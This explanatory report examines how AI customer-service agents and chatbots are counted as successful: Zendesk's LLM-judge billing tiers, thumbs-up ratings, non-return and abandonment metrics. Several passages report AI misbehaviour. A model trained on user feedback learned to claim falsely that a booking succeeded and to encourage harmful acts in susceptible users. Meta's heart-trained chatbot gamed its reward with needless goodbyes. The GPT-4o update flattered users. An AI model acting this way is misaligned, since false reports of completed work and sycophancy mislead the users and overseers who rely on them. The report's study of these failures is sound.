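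Intercom also needs to count hallucinations, because customers sometimes like them. Tabacof described an experiment in which Fin was given more of the earlier conversation before answering. Positive feedback rose sharply, but so did hallucinations, including promises to process refunds that Fin should not have made. The team detected the increase by using language models as judges, and held the change back. After the team rewrote the instructions, hallucinations returned to their previous level and roughly half of the gain in positive feedback remained.

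A legitimate promise can also go unfulfilled. In the forum discussion about customers who change channels, one participant pointed out that Fin can now issue refunds and cancel subscriptions, and that a customer may leave happy whether or not the refund went through. The participant recommended comparing Fin's resolved conversations with the billing records. If the refund never arrives, Intercom will deduct the $0.99 only when the customer returns to the same conversation to complain.

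## Zendesk: a language model decides whether the customer was helped

Like Fin, Zendesk takes a customer's silence as a sign of success, but before it charges for the conversation, an LLM judge reads the transcript and decides whether the AI agent satisfied the customer's request. If a customer gives up after a useless answer, Fin still counts the conversation as resolved, but Zendesk's judge can reject it if the transcript shows that the answer was useless.

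### From silence to a verdict

On its help page about resolution tiers, Zendesk sets out the procedure:

1. The AI agent answers the customer and does not pass the conversation to a human.
2. The customer does not ask for more help during a 72-hour observation window.
3. The judge reads the conversation and decides whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request.
4. If the judge says yes, Zendesk records a verified resolution and charges for it. If the judge says no, Zendesk records a contained resolution, which is free.

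Zendesk (2026) announced these terms in May 2026, defining a verified resolution as a meaningful request that the agent handled, "with additional signals confirming the outcome was complete and satisfactory". The only such signals on the tiers page are the customer's silence and the language model's assessment, so the customer doesn't have to confirm anything.

The judge should catch some obvious failures. In an article criticising its competitors, Zendesk (2026) describes a customer who asks about the status of a refund and is told only how many days refunds usually take. Anyone who reads the exchange can see that the agent never looked up this customer's refund.

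Zendesk's customers had complained about false resolutions before. In May 2024, one wrote in the forum discussion *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* that a bot their company had used unchanged for years now showed about 1,300 automated resolutions in 30 days, many of them false. Their company's plan included 210 a month. The customer wanted Zendesk to count a resolution only when someone clicked to confirm the issue was resolved.

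For some simpler features, Zendesk continued to treat a lack of response as a resolution, without having a language model judge the conversation. Under its earlier rules, an automatic reply triggered by a message's language or sentiment counted as a resolution if nobody answered within 72 hours. Zendesk stopped charging for these replies in May 2026.

Atlassian, which makes software for workplace teams, uses a similar rule for its customer-service agent. According to its page *About customer service agent resolutions*, the agent must give a complete answer without handing the conversation to a person or creating a work item for staff, and an LLM judge must classify the conversation as resolved. The page doesn't mention an observation window, so it is unclear whether a customer who returns the next day cancels the resolution. The agent is free for now, but Atlassian plans to charge per resolution.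 Its income from the agent will then depend on the judge's verdicts, as Zendesk's does.

### Two hours or three days

Zendesk's pages give different lengths for the window. The table compares the earlier rules for its advanced agents with those on the current page, *What are the conversation statuses for AI agents Advanced*.

| Channel | Earlier rule | Current end of a session |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 72 hours after the first message | 72 hours |
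| Messaging | 2 hours after the first message by default, 72 at most | On escalation, or 2 hours by default |
| Voice | No rule given | No figure given |

Putri (2026), in *Zendesk AI agent usage analytics*, says that a voice session ends when the caller hangs up and that the 72 hours for email start at the last message. Zendesk's pages do not confirm either detail, and Putri's employer, eesel, sells its own AI support software.

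The tiers page gives 72 hours without distinguishing between channels. Both pages could be right if a chat session closes after two hours and the judge evaluates it after 72, but Zendesk does not explain how the two periods relate. Under the earlier rules, the judge evaluated a conversation when its session ended, so it could approve a chat two hours after the customer's first message.

Suppose a customer reports a broken internet connection on Monday morning, restarts the router as the agent suggests, and loses the connection again on Tuesday. A judge reading the chat on Monday afternoon will see a solved problem. By Thursday, it could also consider Tuesday's complaint, but only if Zendesk's software connects the two contacts. According to Zendesk's *How does session timeout affect metadata and content in an AI agent*, a customer who writes after the timeout starts a new session without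 the earlier context. In its article on resolution, Zendesk promises not to charge twice for the same issue if the customer returns within 72 hours. However, its earlier rules treated visits through different channels, browsers or devices as separate interactions, so a phone call on Tuesday might not have affected how Monday's chat was judged.

### The same service, reported as 40% and then 60%

On 18 May 2026, Zendesk began changing its headline measure, the automated resolution rate. It now places each conversation in one of four groups. Unassisted conversations contain only small talk or system replies. In assisted escalations, the agent contributes before a human takes over. Contained and verified resolutions make up the rest. If $U$, $E$, $C$ and $V$ are the numbers in each group, the old and new rates are

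$$R_{\text{old}} = \frac{V}{U+E+C+V}, \qquad R_{\text{new}} = \frac{C+V}{U+E+C+V}.$$

Here is an invented month with 1,000 conversations:

| Outcome | Conversations | In the old rate | In the new rate | Billed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 100 | No | No | No |
| Assisted escalation | 300 | No | No | No |
| Contained | 200 | No | Yes | No |
| Verified | 400 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rate | | 40% | 60% | |

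The rate rises by 20 percentage points even though the agent gives the same answers to the same customers, and the business still pays for 400 resolutions. Zendesk told businesses that they might see an increase.

The judge did not approve the 200 extra conversations. On the older dashboard, Zendesk labelled a conversation "Not resolved" if the judge had evaluated it and found that it was not an automated resolution. Such conversations now appear to count as contained, which makes them automated resolutions. Zendesk's *Understanding the AI agents dashboard in analyst copilot EAP* describes the headline rate on a newer dashboard as the share of issues that an AI agent "fully resolved". Yet the company's guide to the measure, *Automated resolution rate*, recommends excluding "contained" interactions in which the user gives up.

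Zendesk says it changed the statuses because the old ones dated from before its agents could carry out tasks and no longer captured the value the agents provide. Customers had also complained that they couldn't tell which statuses they would pay for. In an earlier announcement, Zendesk (2026) said that email, messaging and voice had each used different definitions.

These are good reasons to report contained resolutions, and some of those customers probably did get what they needed. Zendesk also doesn't charge more because of the higher rate. But it could have reported the two kinds of resolution separately. Their sum mainly measures how many conversations the agent kept away from human staff.

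A manager with a target for the headline rate could raise it by making human help harder to find. If 100 of the 300 escalated customers could no longer reach a person and gave up, their conversations might count as contained. That would raise the headline rate from 60% to 70% and leave the verified rate at 40%. The business would also save the cost of 100 human conversations, so it would see no reason on its dashboard or its invoice to avoid the change.

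In *Zendesk AI Review 2026*, Díaz (2026) advises against comparing rates from before and after May. That is sound advice for saved reports and published case studies, but Zendesk is recalculating up to two years of past conversations, so the dashboard should eventually use one formula throughout. A manager who saved a figure of 40% in April may later see 60% on the dashboard for the same month.

### The people behind the judge

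People have to choose the standard that an LLM judge applies. For example, they must decide whether an agent has resolved a request when it correctly refuses a refund, or when it gives instructions that the customer hasn't yet followed. Zendesk's help pages say only that the judge checks whether the agent "satisfactorily resolved" the request, which doesn't settle either case.

According to Stauber, who leads digital success for AI at Salesforce, the company tests its Agentforce assistant with several hundred invented questions based on real support data. For each question, support engineers and product experts define what a good answer must contain, and the company writes these criteria into the judge's prompt. The judge uses them to assess whether an answer is relevant, correct and complete, but doesn't assess whether a customer's problem was solved.

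People also have to supply the labels for checking a judge, since a second model may make the same mistakes as the first. Díaz, who works for Zendesk's competitor Aissist and acknowledges the conflict of interest, found no published accuracy rate or outside audit of Zendesk's judge. She also reports finding no documented way to dispute a verdict, but Zendesk tells customers who disagree with a tier to contact its support team. Administrators can read the judge's explanation for a verified resolution, according to Zendesk's page on tracking usage, and can send feedback on how well the agent answered, according to its page on transcripts.

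Zendesk does not say whether it uses this feedback to test or correct the judge. If it does, the disputes alone would give a biased sample. A business has a financial reason to report a resolution wrongly marked as verified, but no reason to report one marked as contained that did help the customer, because it would then have to pay for it. Customers, who know best whether the agent helped, don't see the verdict.

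Zendesk asks some customers to rate a conversation from 1 to 5. It could publish how often the language model approves conversations that customers rated 1 or 2, as Microsoft has compared chatbot users' ratings with judgments of whether the task was completed. This would leave out customers who didn't answer the survey.

### How often judges agree with people

Published tests of LLM judges give reasons for caution, although none tested Zendesk's. Zendesk's judge could share the weakness Advani found, a tendency to accept confident closing messages as true, because it too has only the conversation as evidence.

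*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 LLM judges with human experts on 1,302 recorded attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on websites. No judge reached 70% precision, which is the share of attempts it called successful that the experts also called successful. If a support desk's judge had 70% precision, 120 of the 400 verified resolutions in the example above would be false. Web tasks differ from support conversations, however, and newer models may be considerably better judges.

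A better model will probably make fewer reading errors, such as mistaking an "ok" for approval. But suppose the agent writes "I've issued your refund of $80", the customer replies "great, thanks", and the payment system then rejects the transaction. The transcript is identical to one in which the money arrives, so even a very capable judge can't tell the two cases apart from the text. A human expert who read only the transcript would approve both, so high agreement between judge and expert would not rule out this kind of false completion.

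Anthropic uses a similar method on a much larger scale in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people and businesses use its Claude models. For the January 2026 report, Claude read samples of conversations and estimated whether it had completed the task and how long a person would have needed. In requests sent by companies' software, the estimated success rate fell from about 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. In chats with people, it fell more slowly with task length. Anthropic suggests this may be because people split long tasks into steps and correct Claude along the way, and because they bring it tasks they expect it to complete.

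The judge's evidence may also explain part of that difference. A person in a chat may report that a formula gave an error, but software often takes the output and sends nothing back, so the judge has only the output to assess. The estimates are useful for seeing broad patterns in work that no one could review by hand. They are weaker as a count of completed tasks, because Claude is grading Claude and doesn't see whether anybody could use the spreadsheet or program afterwards.

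### Checking the records instead

For many support requests, a program can check the outcome in a database. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench* around such checks. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent under test has to help while following a written company policy. The agent can use software tools to look up orders, change bookings and issue refunds. When the conversation ends, the benchmark compares the database with the correct final state for that task. It also checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. An agent that promises a refund without issuing one fails, even if the simulated customer is satisfied. A successor, *τ²-bench* (2025), adds telecom problems in which the customer also has to act, such as by changing a phone setting.

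A benchmark's designers decide what the correct final state is, and they can miss a legitimate solution. Anthropic's November 2025 announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 described a *τ²-bench* task in which a customer wanted to change a basic economy flight. The airline's policy forbade such changes, so the designers expected the agent to refuse. But the policy did allow a change of cabin, so the model upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight. The benchmark recorded a failure, although the customer would have got the new flight within the rules as written.

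A check on the final state can also be too easy to pass. In some tasks the agent should refuse the request, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, showed that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in *τ-bench*. A customer who received no reply would be unlikely to consider the task completed, even if the records were correct. For such requests, the transcript contains evidence that the database doesn't, such as whether the agent explained the refusal.

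Live support requests don't come with a defined correct final state, but a business can write rules for common ones. For example, after any promised refund, the payment records must show the right amount going to the right customer within five days. Staff could also check a sample by hand, using both the transcript and the records. Suppose they check 100 verified and 100 contained conversations chosen at random from the invented month, and find that the agent solved the problem in 80 of the first group and 30 of the second. At those rates, the agent would have solved an estimated 320 of all 400 verified conversations and 60 of all 200 contained ones, for a total of 380, or 38% of the month's conversations. The verified rate of 40% would be close to that only because the judge's 80 false approvals nearly offset the 60 solved problems it rejected.

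## ChatGPT and other chatbots: an answer counts when the user presses thumbs-up

A support desk can check an AI agent's promise against its payment records, but no such record shows whether a chatbot's advice about a lease or a family quarrel helped, so the user is the easiest person to ask. ChatGPT and several rivals put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside their answers. Researchers use the clicks to calculate the positive feedback share, the number of thumbs-up divided by the total number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

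This measure relies on the user's judgement, usually just after they have read the answer. They can tell whether the answer is clear and covers the question, but often not whether it is true, and any advice has not yet had time to work or fail. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude who had it write their personal messages and replied to the drafts with "perfect". In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent messages that Claude wrote or coached them on, and many regretted it immediately. If any of them had pressed thumbs-up on the draft, the log would probably still show a success.

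### The few who vote

Most answers never get a rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined how 372 professional developers used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and left 98% of conversations unrated. Users gave ratings more often to BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that 31% of the chatbot's users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that users rated about 4.5% of its replies. People who visit a research demonstration presumably expect to give feedback.

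Users report voting more often than these logs suggest. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users. Of the roughly 400 who reported how often they pressed the thumbs buttons, 29% said they did so most times or every time they used ChatGPT. One session can contain many answers, which would explain part of the difference. People may also overestimate how often they vote.

A small sample of votes can mislead when the voters differ from other users. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 8,000 of them help. If 0.5% of the helped users press thumbs-up and 3% of the others press thumbs-down, the company receives 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. The positive feedback share is 40%, half the true success rate. If a new version fails just as often but irritates users less, and only 1.5% of the unhelped users press thumbs-down, the share rises to 57%.

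Written reactions seem to over-represent unhappy users. In the Google data, about 7% of turns contained a negative message and 1% a positive one. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of users' messages contained positive feedback, because people often end the conversation once they are satisfied. Other signals tend to over-represent happy users. Users of Meta's chatbot can add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, to a reply. They do this for about 0.1% of replies, mostly in emotional or personal conversations and often to say goodbye.

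The mix of voters can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues point out that as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will vote in response to them, so a larger share of ratings will come from other kinds of conversation.

### Ratings and judged completion at Microsoft

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, used ratings to find out which kinds of work a chatbot does well. They took two samples of about 100,000 conversations that people in the United States had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between January and September 2024. One was a random sample of all conversations, and the other included only conversations with at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model matched each conversation to work activities from a list of 332. For each activity, the researchers calculated the share of ratings in the second sample that were positive. They also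 had a language model judge whether Copilot had completed the user's task.

The two measures largely agreed about which activities went well, with a correlation above 0.75. Writing and explaining did well on both, while data analysis and image generation did badly. This is better evidence for ratings than GitHub had for its acceptance rate, because the second measure did not come from the same user. The researchers still relied mainly on judged completion, which they could calculate for every conversation, because they suspected strong selection bias in the ratings.

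The correlation compares averages for whole activities, so it does not show that a thumbs-up identifies a completed task. Suppose users approve of 90% of explanations and 60% of data analyses, and the judge considers 85% and 55% of them complete. Both averages are higher for explanations, but users might still approve of finished and unfinished data analyses equally often. In that case, a company could reasonably use the ratings to decide that data analysis needs attention, but not to identify which analyses failed.

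The judge is also an uncertain standard. In a human check on another collection of chats, its agreement with two people was 0.29 and 0.12, and their agreement with each other was only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even people with no stake in the answer often find it hard to tell from the transcript whether a chatbot has completed a task.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

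On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal affects the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

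An example with invented scores shows how a shift in weights can change which answer wins.

| Answer | Primary score | Thumbs score | Total with weights of 80% and 20% | Total with weights of 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The primary signal prefers the candid answer throughout, but with the second set of weights, training teaches the model to flatter.

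The thumbs signal was one of several changes in the update, which also altered how the model used memory and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" in the sycophancy once they were combined. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Its account does not describe a version trained without the thumbs signal, which would have helped to isolate the signal's effect.

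Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The company judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and how much people use the model. The ratings were therefore used in both training and testing, much like the overlap in Cursor's trials of Composer.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, mostly in its tone and style. The company had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process. Its numbers were favourable, and it launched the model despite the testers' impressions because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

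OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and watched the early reactions over the weekend. To reduce the harm, on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its launch process so that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could stop a release even when user trials looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

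*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter of OpenAI's two accounts of the episode, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and that future training would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it still described as often useful. Later in 2025, it said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured usefulness over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

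### Training on feedback from simulated users

Two experiments from 2024 had already isolated the effect of training on approval, using small models that are now well out of date. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers then trained the model with a method that needs only answers marked good or bad, as with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and repeated the cycle several times.

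In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. When the model admitted the error, the user tended to give negative feedback. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. Training directly rewarded the first response, a false completion, because the user rated the answer before discovering that no ticket had been booked.

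Another setting simulated therapy with users who wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs. At first, all of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The researchers then limited this behaviour to 2% of users, whose background details suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to give the rest appropriate advice. It could still distinguish these users when the background contained other clues instead of signs of gullibility.

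The model earns the most reward by treating susceptible users differently from everyone else, and a company that looks at averages will struggle to see this. If encouragement raised the thumbs-up rate among the susceptible 2% of users from 40% to 90%, the rate for all users would rise by one percentage point. A reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. In the experiment, scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed little or no change.

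This could be worse if susceptible users vote more often than others. If the susceptible 2% voted five times as often as other users, they would supply about 9% of the ratings.

Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, but this did little in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. They also tried having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, however, this filtering led the model to stop lying and talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

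The experiment included no real users, and the researchers wrote the prompts that made simulated users reward bad behaviour. They also concede that the feedback in one of their four settings was unrealistic. Their results show what a model can learn if some users vote this way, but not how many real users do. Training produced similar problems in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, about three times the size of the original model.

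In the second experiment, by Wen and colleagues, training raised people's approval but barely improved correctness. One of the reward models was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put their own questions to two models and choose the better answer. For questions about long passages, evaluators had to decide which of two answers was right. Training the model with this reward raised the evaluators' error rate from 40.8% to 48.2%. Training it with a reward based on judgements about this task raised the error rate from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

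The trained model had become better at arguing for wrong answers. In one case, it supported a claim about the funding of academic journals with invented quotations and economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The earlier model also made things up, but its inventions were sometimes irrelevant or contradicted its answer. Chatbot users would often have less to check an answer against than these evaluators, who had the passage in front of them.

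### Meta trains a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta ran a live test with users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers trained a reward model to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart. They used a million replies from Meta's chatbot, 100,000 of which users had given a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to return the following week.

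They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. Training rewarded all three for answers predicted to be helpful and safe, based on experts' judgements, and also rewarded two of them for answers predicted to receive hearts. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No heart reward | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
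| Hearts per million replies, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version received 28% more hearts, a rise from 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies. Hearts give no information about the other 998,720 replies. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95% interval from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. Han and colleagues say in their summary that the method can raise hearts by up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but the version that achieved 28% lost 16% of its helpfulness score.

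Some of the extra hearts came from reward hacking. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart, because people often give one as they leave. The aggressive version began to end conversations for no reason, sometimes saying goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, though a user whose problem was only partly solved might have needed one.

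The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Users give hearts to factual answers that seem correct, but the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also sometimes marked down proper refusals, since users seldom give hearts to them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found a related pattern in two public collections of chats, where users' messages were slightly more toxic than average when the user went on to praise the answer.

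Better prediction might not have solved this. Across ten earlier models that had not been trained on hearts, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts. It also correctly predicted that the aggressive version would receive the most. The reward model was good at identifying the responses people give hearts to, which are often warm goodbyes.

### Newer evidence on accuracy and approval

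Studies from 2026 use newer models and much larger sets of ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions to create four assistants. One put accuracy ahead of agreement but remained respectful, one had no added instructions, one was mildly sycophantic, and one was strongly sycophantic. All four did about equally well on a general knowledge test. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the assistant that prioritized accuracy ended up right 82% of the time, the one with no added instructions 60%, and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

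The researchers then assigned 200 people at random to one of the assistants to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On average, participants rated their satisfaction with the accurate assistant at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. They also rated it lower for trust, at 3.73 compared with 4.26. The researchers asked every participant for a rating, so the result cannot be due to an unusual minority who choose to vote.

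The two sycophantic assistants did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users a great deal. People who talked to the accurate assistant became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary assistant. People probably don't enjoy losing confidence, even though it may be a good result of a discussion.

In a separate study, 198 people each wrote two emails with feedback from one of the four assistants. The quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between assistants, though the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy, approval and writing quality in three different tasks, so they did not show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. The accurate assistant's tone may also have lowered its ratings, and a version that disagreed more warmly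 might have closed some of the gap.

Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model flagged conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed Claude moral judgements or personal decisions. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average where users had acted on Claude's words or judgements in a way that did not reflect their own values, and users often expressed regret in those conversations.

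The contrast suggests that ratings can reflect harm once the user has noticed it. Someone who has sent a disastrous message knows that the advice was bad, while someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy does not. The data don't show whether these users would have preferred a different answer. Serious cases are also rare, with the most common severe type appearing in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary Claude conversations.

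Training on people's preferences also does not have to reproduce everything in the raw votes. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to lead a model to take over the user's judgement, and had the reward model choose among up to 32 answers to each. The answers it chose were about as likely to do this as the average answer. That is a weaker bias than the thumbs data would suggest, but the reward model also did little to discourage the behaviour.

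### What a thumbs-down can find

OpenAI says a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", and the BlenderBot 3 data gives this some support. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge samples of the chatbot's replies, with three people voting on each.

| User's reaction | Share of replies that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| No rating | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down: other reason | 70.5% |
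| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 38.4% |

When the reasons are weighted by how often users chose them, about 49% of all disliked replies were good. A reply with a thumbs-down was therefore 34 percentage points less likely to be good than an unrated one, while a reply with a thumbs-up was only seven points more likely to be good. An engineer looking for bad replies would find about three times as many among disliked replies as in a random sample of the same size. Checking only disliked replies would still miss most of the bad ones, because on these figures users gave a thumbs-down to only about 6% of the replies that crowdworkers would have judged bad.

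Xu and colleagues trained a new version of the chatbot on users' thumbs ratings and the crowdworkers' labels. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of its replies good, up from 85.3% for the original. The improvement cannot be attributed to the ratings alone, but using them did not prevent a large gain by a standard other than users' own approval. The researchers also had to guard against users who tried to teach the chatbot bad behaviour.

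When users and crowdworkers disagree, the users are sometimes right, because they know things about the task that an outsider does not. Han and colleagues argue that expert raters follow researchers' guidelines, which may not reflect what ordinary users care about. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* found that real conversations covered a wider range of requests than two standard collections of paid raters' preferences. Designers who never looked at users' reactions would not learn about needs that their guidelines had left out.

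User feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend after the launch, and it helped the company recognise its mistake with GPT-4o. OpenAI does not say how much of that feedback came from the thumbs buttons and how much from people describing what the model had said to them.

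## Non-return: success is inferred from the user's absence

Most chatbot users never press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but a company can record whether they come back. Support desks usually assume that a customer who stays away got what they needed, because people with unsolved problems tend to complain again. Fin's 24-hour rule relies on this assumption.

Customers sometimes stay away even when their problem hasn't been solved. Suppose someone asks a bank's chatbot why a card payment failed, reads the answer and never writes again. The chat log would be the same whether the answer solved the problem or the customer gave up and paid in cash, phoned the bank, moved to another bank, or believed a wrong answer and hasn't yet tried the card again.

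Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues (2026) at Nubank, a digital bank, warn in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that a single poor support conversation can drive customers away. Customers who leave are the most expensive ones for the bank to misread. Nubank tracks the share of support needs resolved without a human and surveys customers straight after a conversation. These two measures often conflict. Handing frustrated customers to staff raises satisfaction but lowers the share that the AI handles alone.

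### Searchers who leave without clicking

Search engineers studied this problem first. They called a query abandoned if the user neither clicked a result nor searched again, and at first they generally took abandonment as a failure. Three Google researchers, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), argued in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* that some of these searches had succeeded, and they called such cases good abandonment. For example, a person who searches for "weather New York, NY" can read the forecast on the results page and leave without clicking anything.

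The researchers sampled queries from Google's logs in the autumn of 2008, choosing those followed by no click or further query within 24 hours. They could not tell from the logs what each person wanted or whether they had found it, so they judged from the wording of the query whether an ideal results page could have answered it.

| Country | Mobile: abandoned queries a results page could answer | PC: abandoned queries a results page could answer |
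|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures are upper limits, because Google's real results pages were not ideal. In every sample, the researchers found that 8% to 15% of abandoned queries, such as "taxi fare nyc from la guardia", could have had an answer on the page but did not. For mobile searches in the United States, that leaves 40% to 47% of abandoned queries that the page answered or might have answered. An engineer therefore can't safely treat abandonment as either failure or success.

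Knowing the type of request helps in judging whether a user's absence means success. In the United States, local addresses and phone numbers, which a searcher can read at a glance, made up 43% of the answerable mobile queries, compared with under 28% on PCs. A support desk could likewise trust silence more after a question about opening hours than after one about a disputed charge.

### A fault that raised Bing's queries and revenue

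Heavy use can also mislead. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug showed some users very poor results. Those users each made over 10% more distinct queries, and revenue per user rose by over 30%. Bing's executives had long-term goals for both its share of all queries and its revenue, so by these measures the bug looked like a large success.

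People searched again because the first results had not helped them, and they clicked on more advertisements because these were now more relevant by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three parts:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

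A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't show which version is better. Queries per session is an ambiguous measure, because a high count may mean that people are struggling and a low count may mean that they have given up. The team therefore preferred sessions per user, assuming that satisfied people search with Bing more often.

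Suppose 1,000 users each have ten sessions a month with two queries per session, which makes 20,000 queries. A fault then raises queries per session to 2.2, and annoyed users cut their sessions to 9.5 a month. Total queries rise 4.5% to 20,900 while sessions per user fall 5%, so a team that tracked only total queries would keep the fault.

A weakness of sessions per user is that someone who fails to find an answer and tries again an hour later has started a second session. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks, but they had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began.

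### First contact resolution

Call centres have long measured first contact resolution, or first call resolution when it covers only the telephone. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the US tax agency (the IRS), defines it as the percentage of calls resolved on the first attempt, without staff having to refer the caller elsewhere or call back. The Service says the industry standard is above 70%.

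That definition requires somebody to know whether the call resolved the customer's issue, and companies often use repeat contacts as a substitute. In a 2015 poll reported in Call Centre Helper's *The Difference Between Measuring Repeat Contacts and First Contact Resolution*, 28% of contact centres measured first contact resolution this way. This method is attractive because the phone system already logs how often each customer calls. But a repeat contact may concern a different issue, and call centres count repeats over periods ranging from one day to 30. Two companies that both report 70% first contact resolution may therefore provide quite different service.

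According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Improving IRS Telephone Service*, the IRS surveys callers on whether their needs were met and whether they expect the call to prevent future contact. The agency also counts a "first touch resolution" when a taxpayer makes one call or office visit and no other within 90 days.

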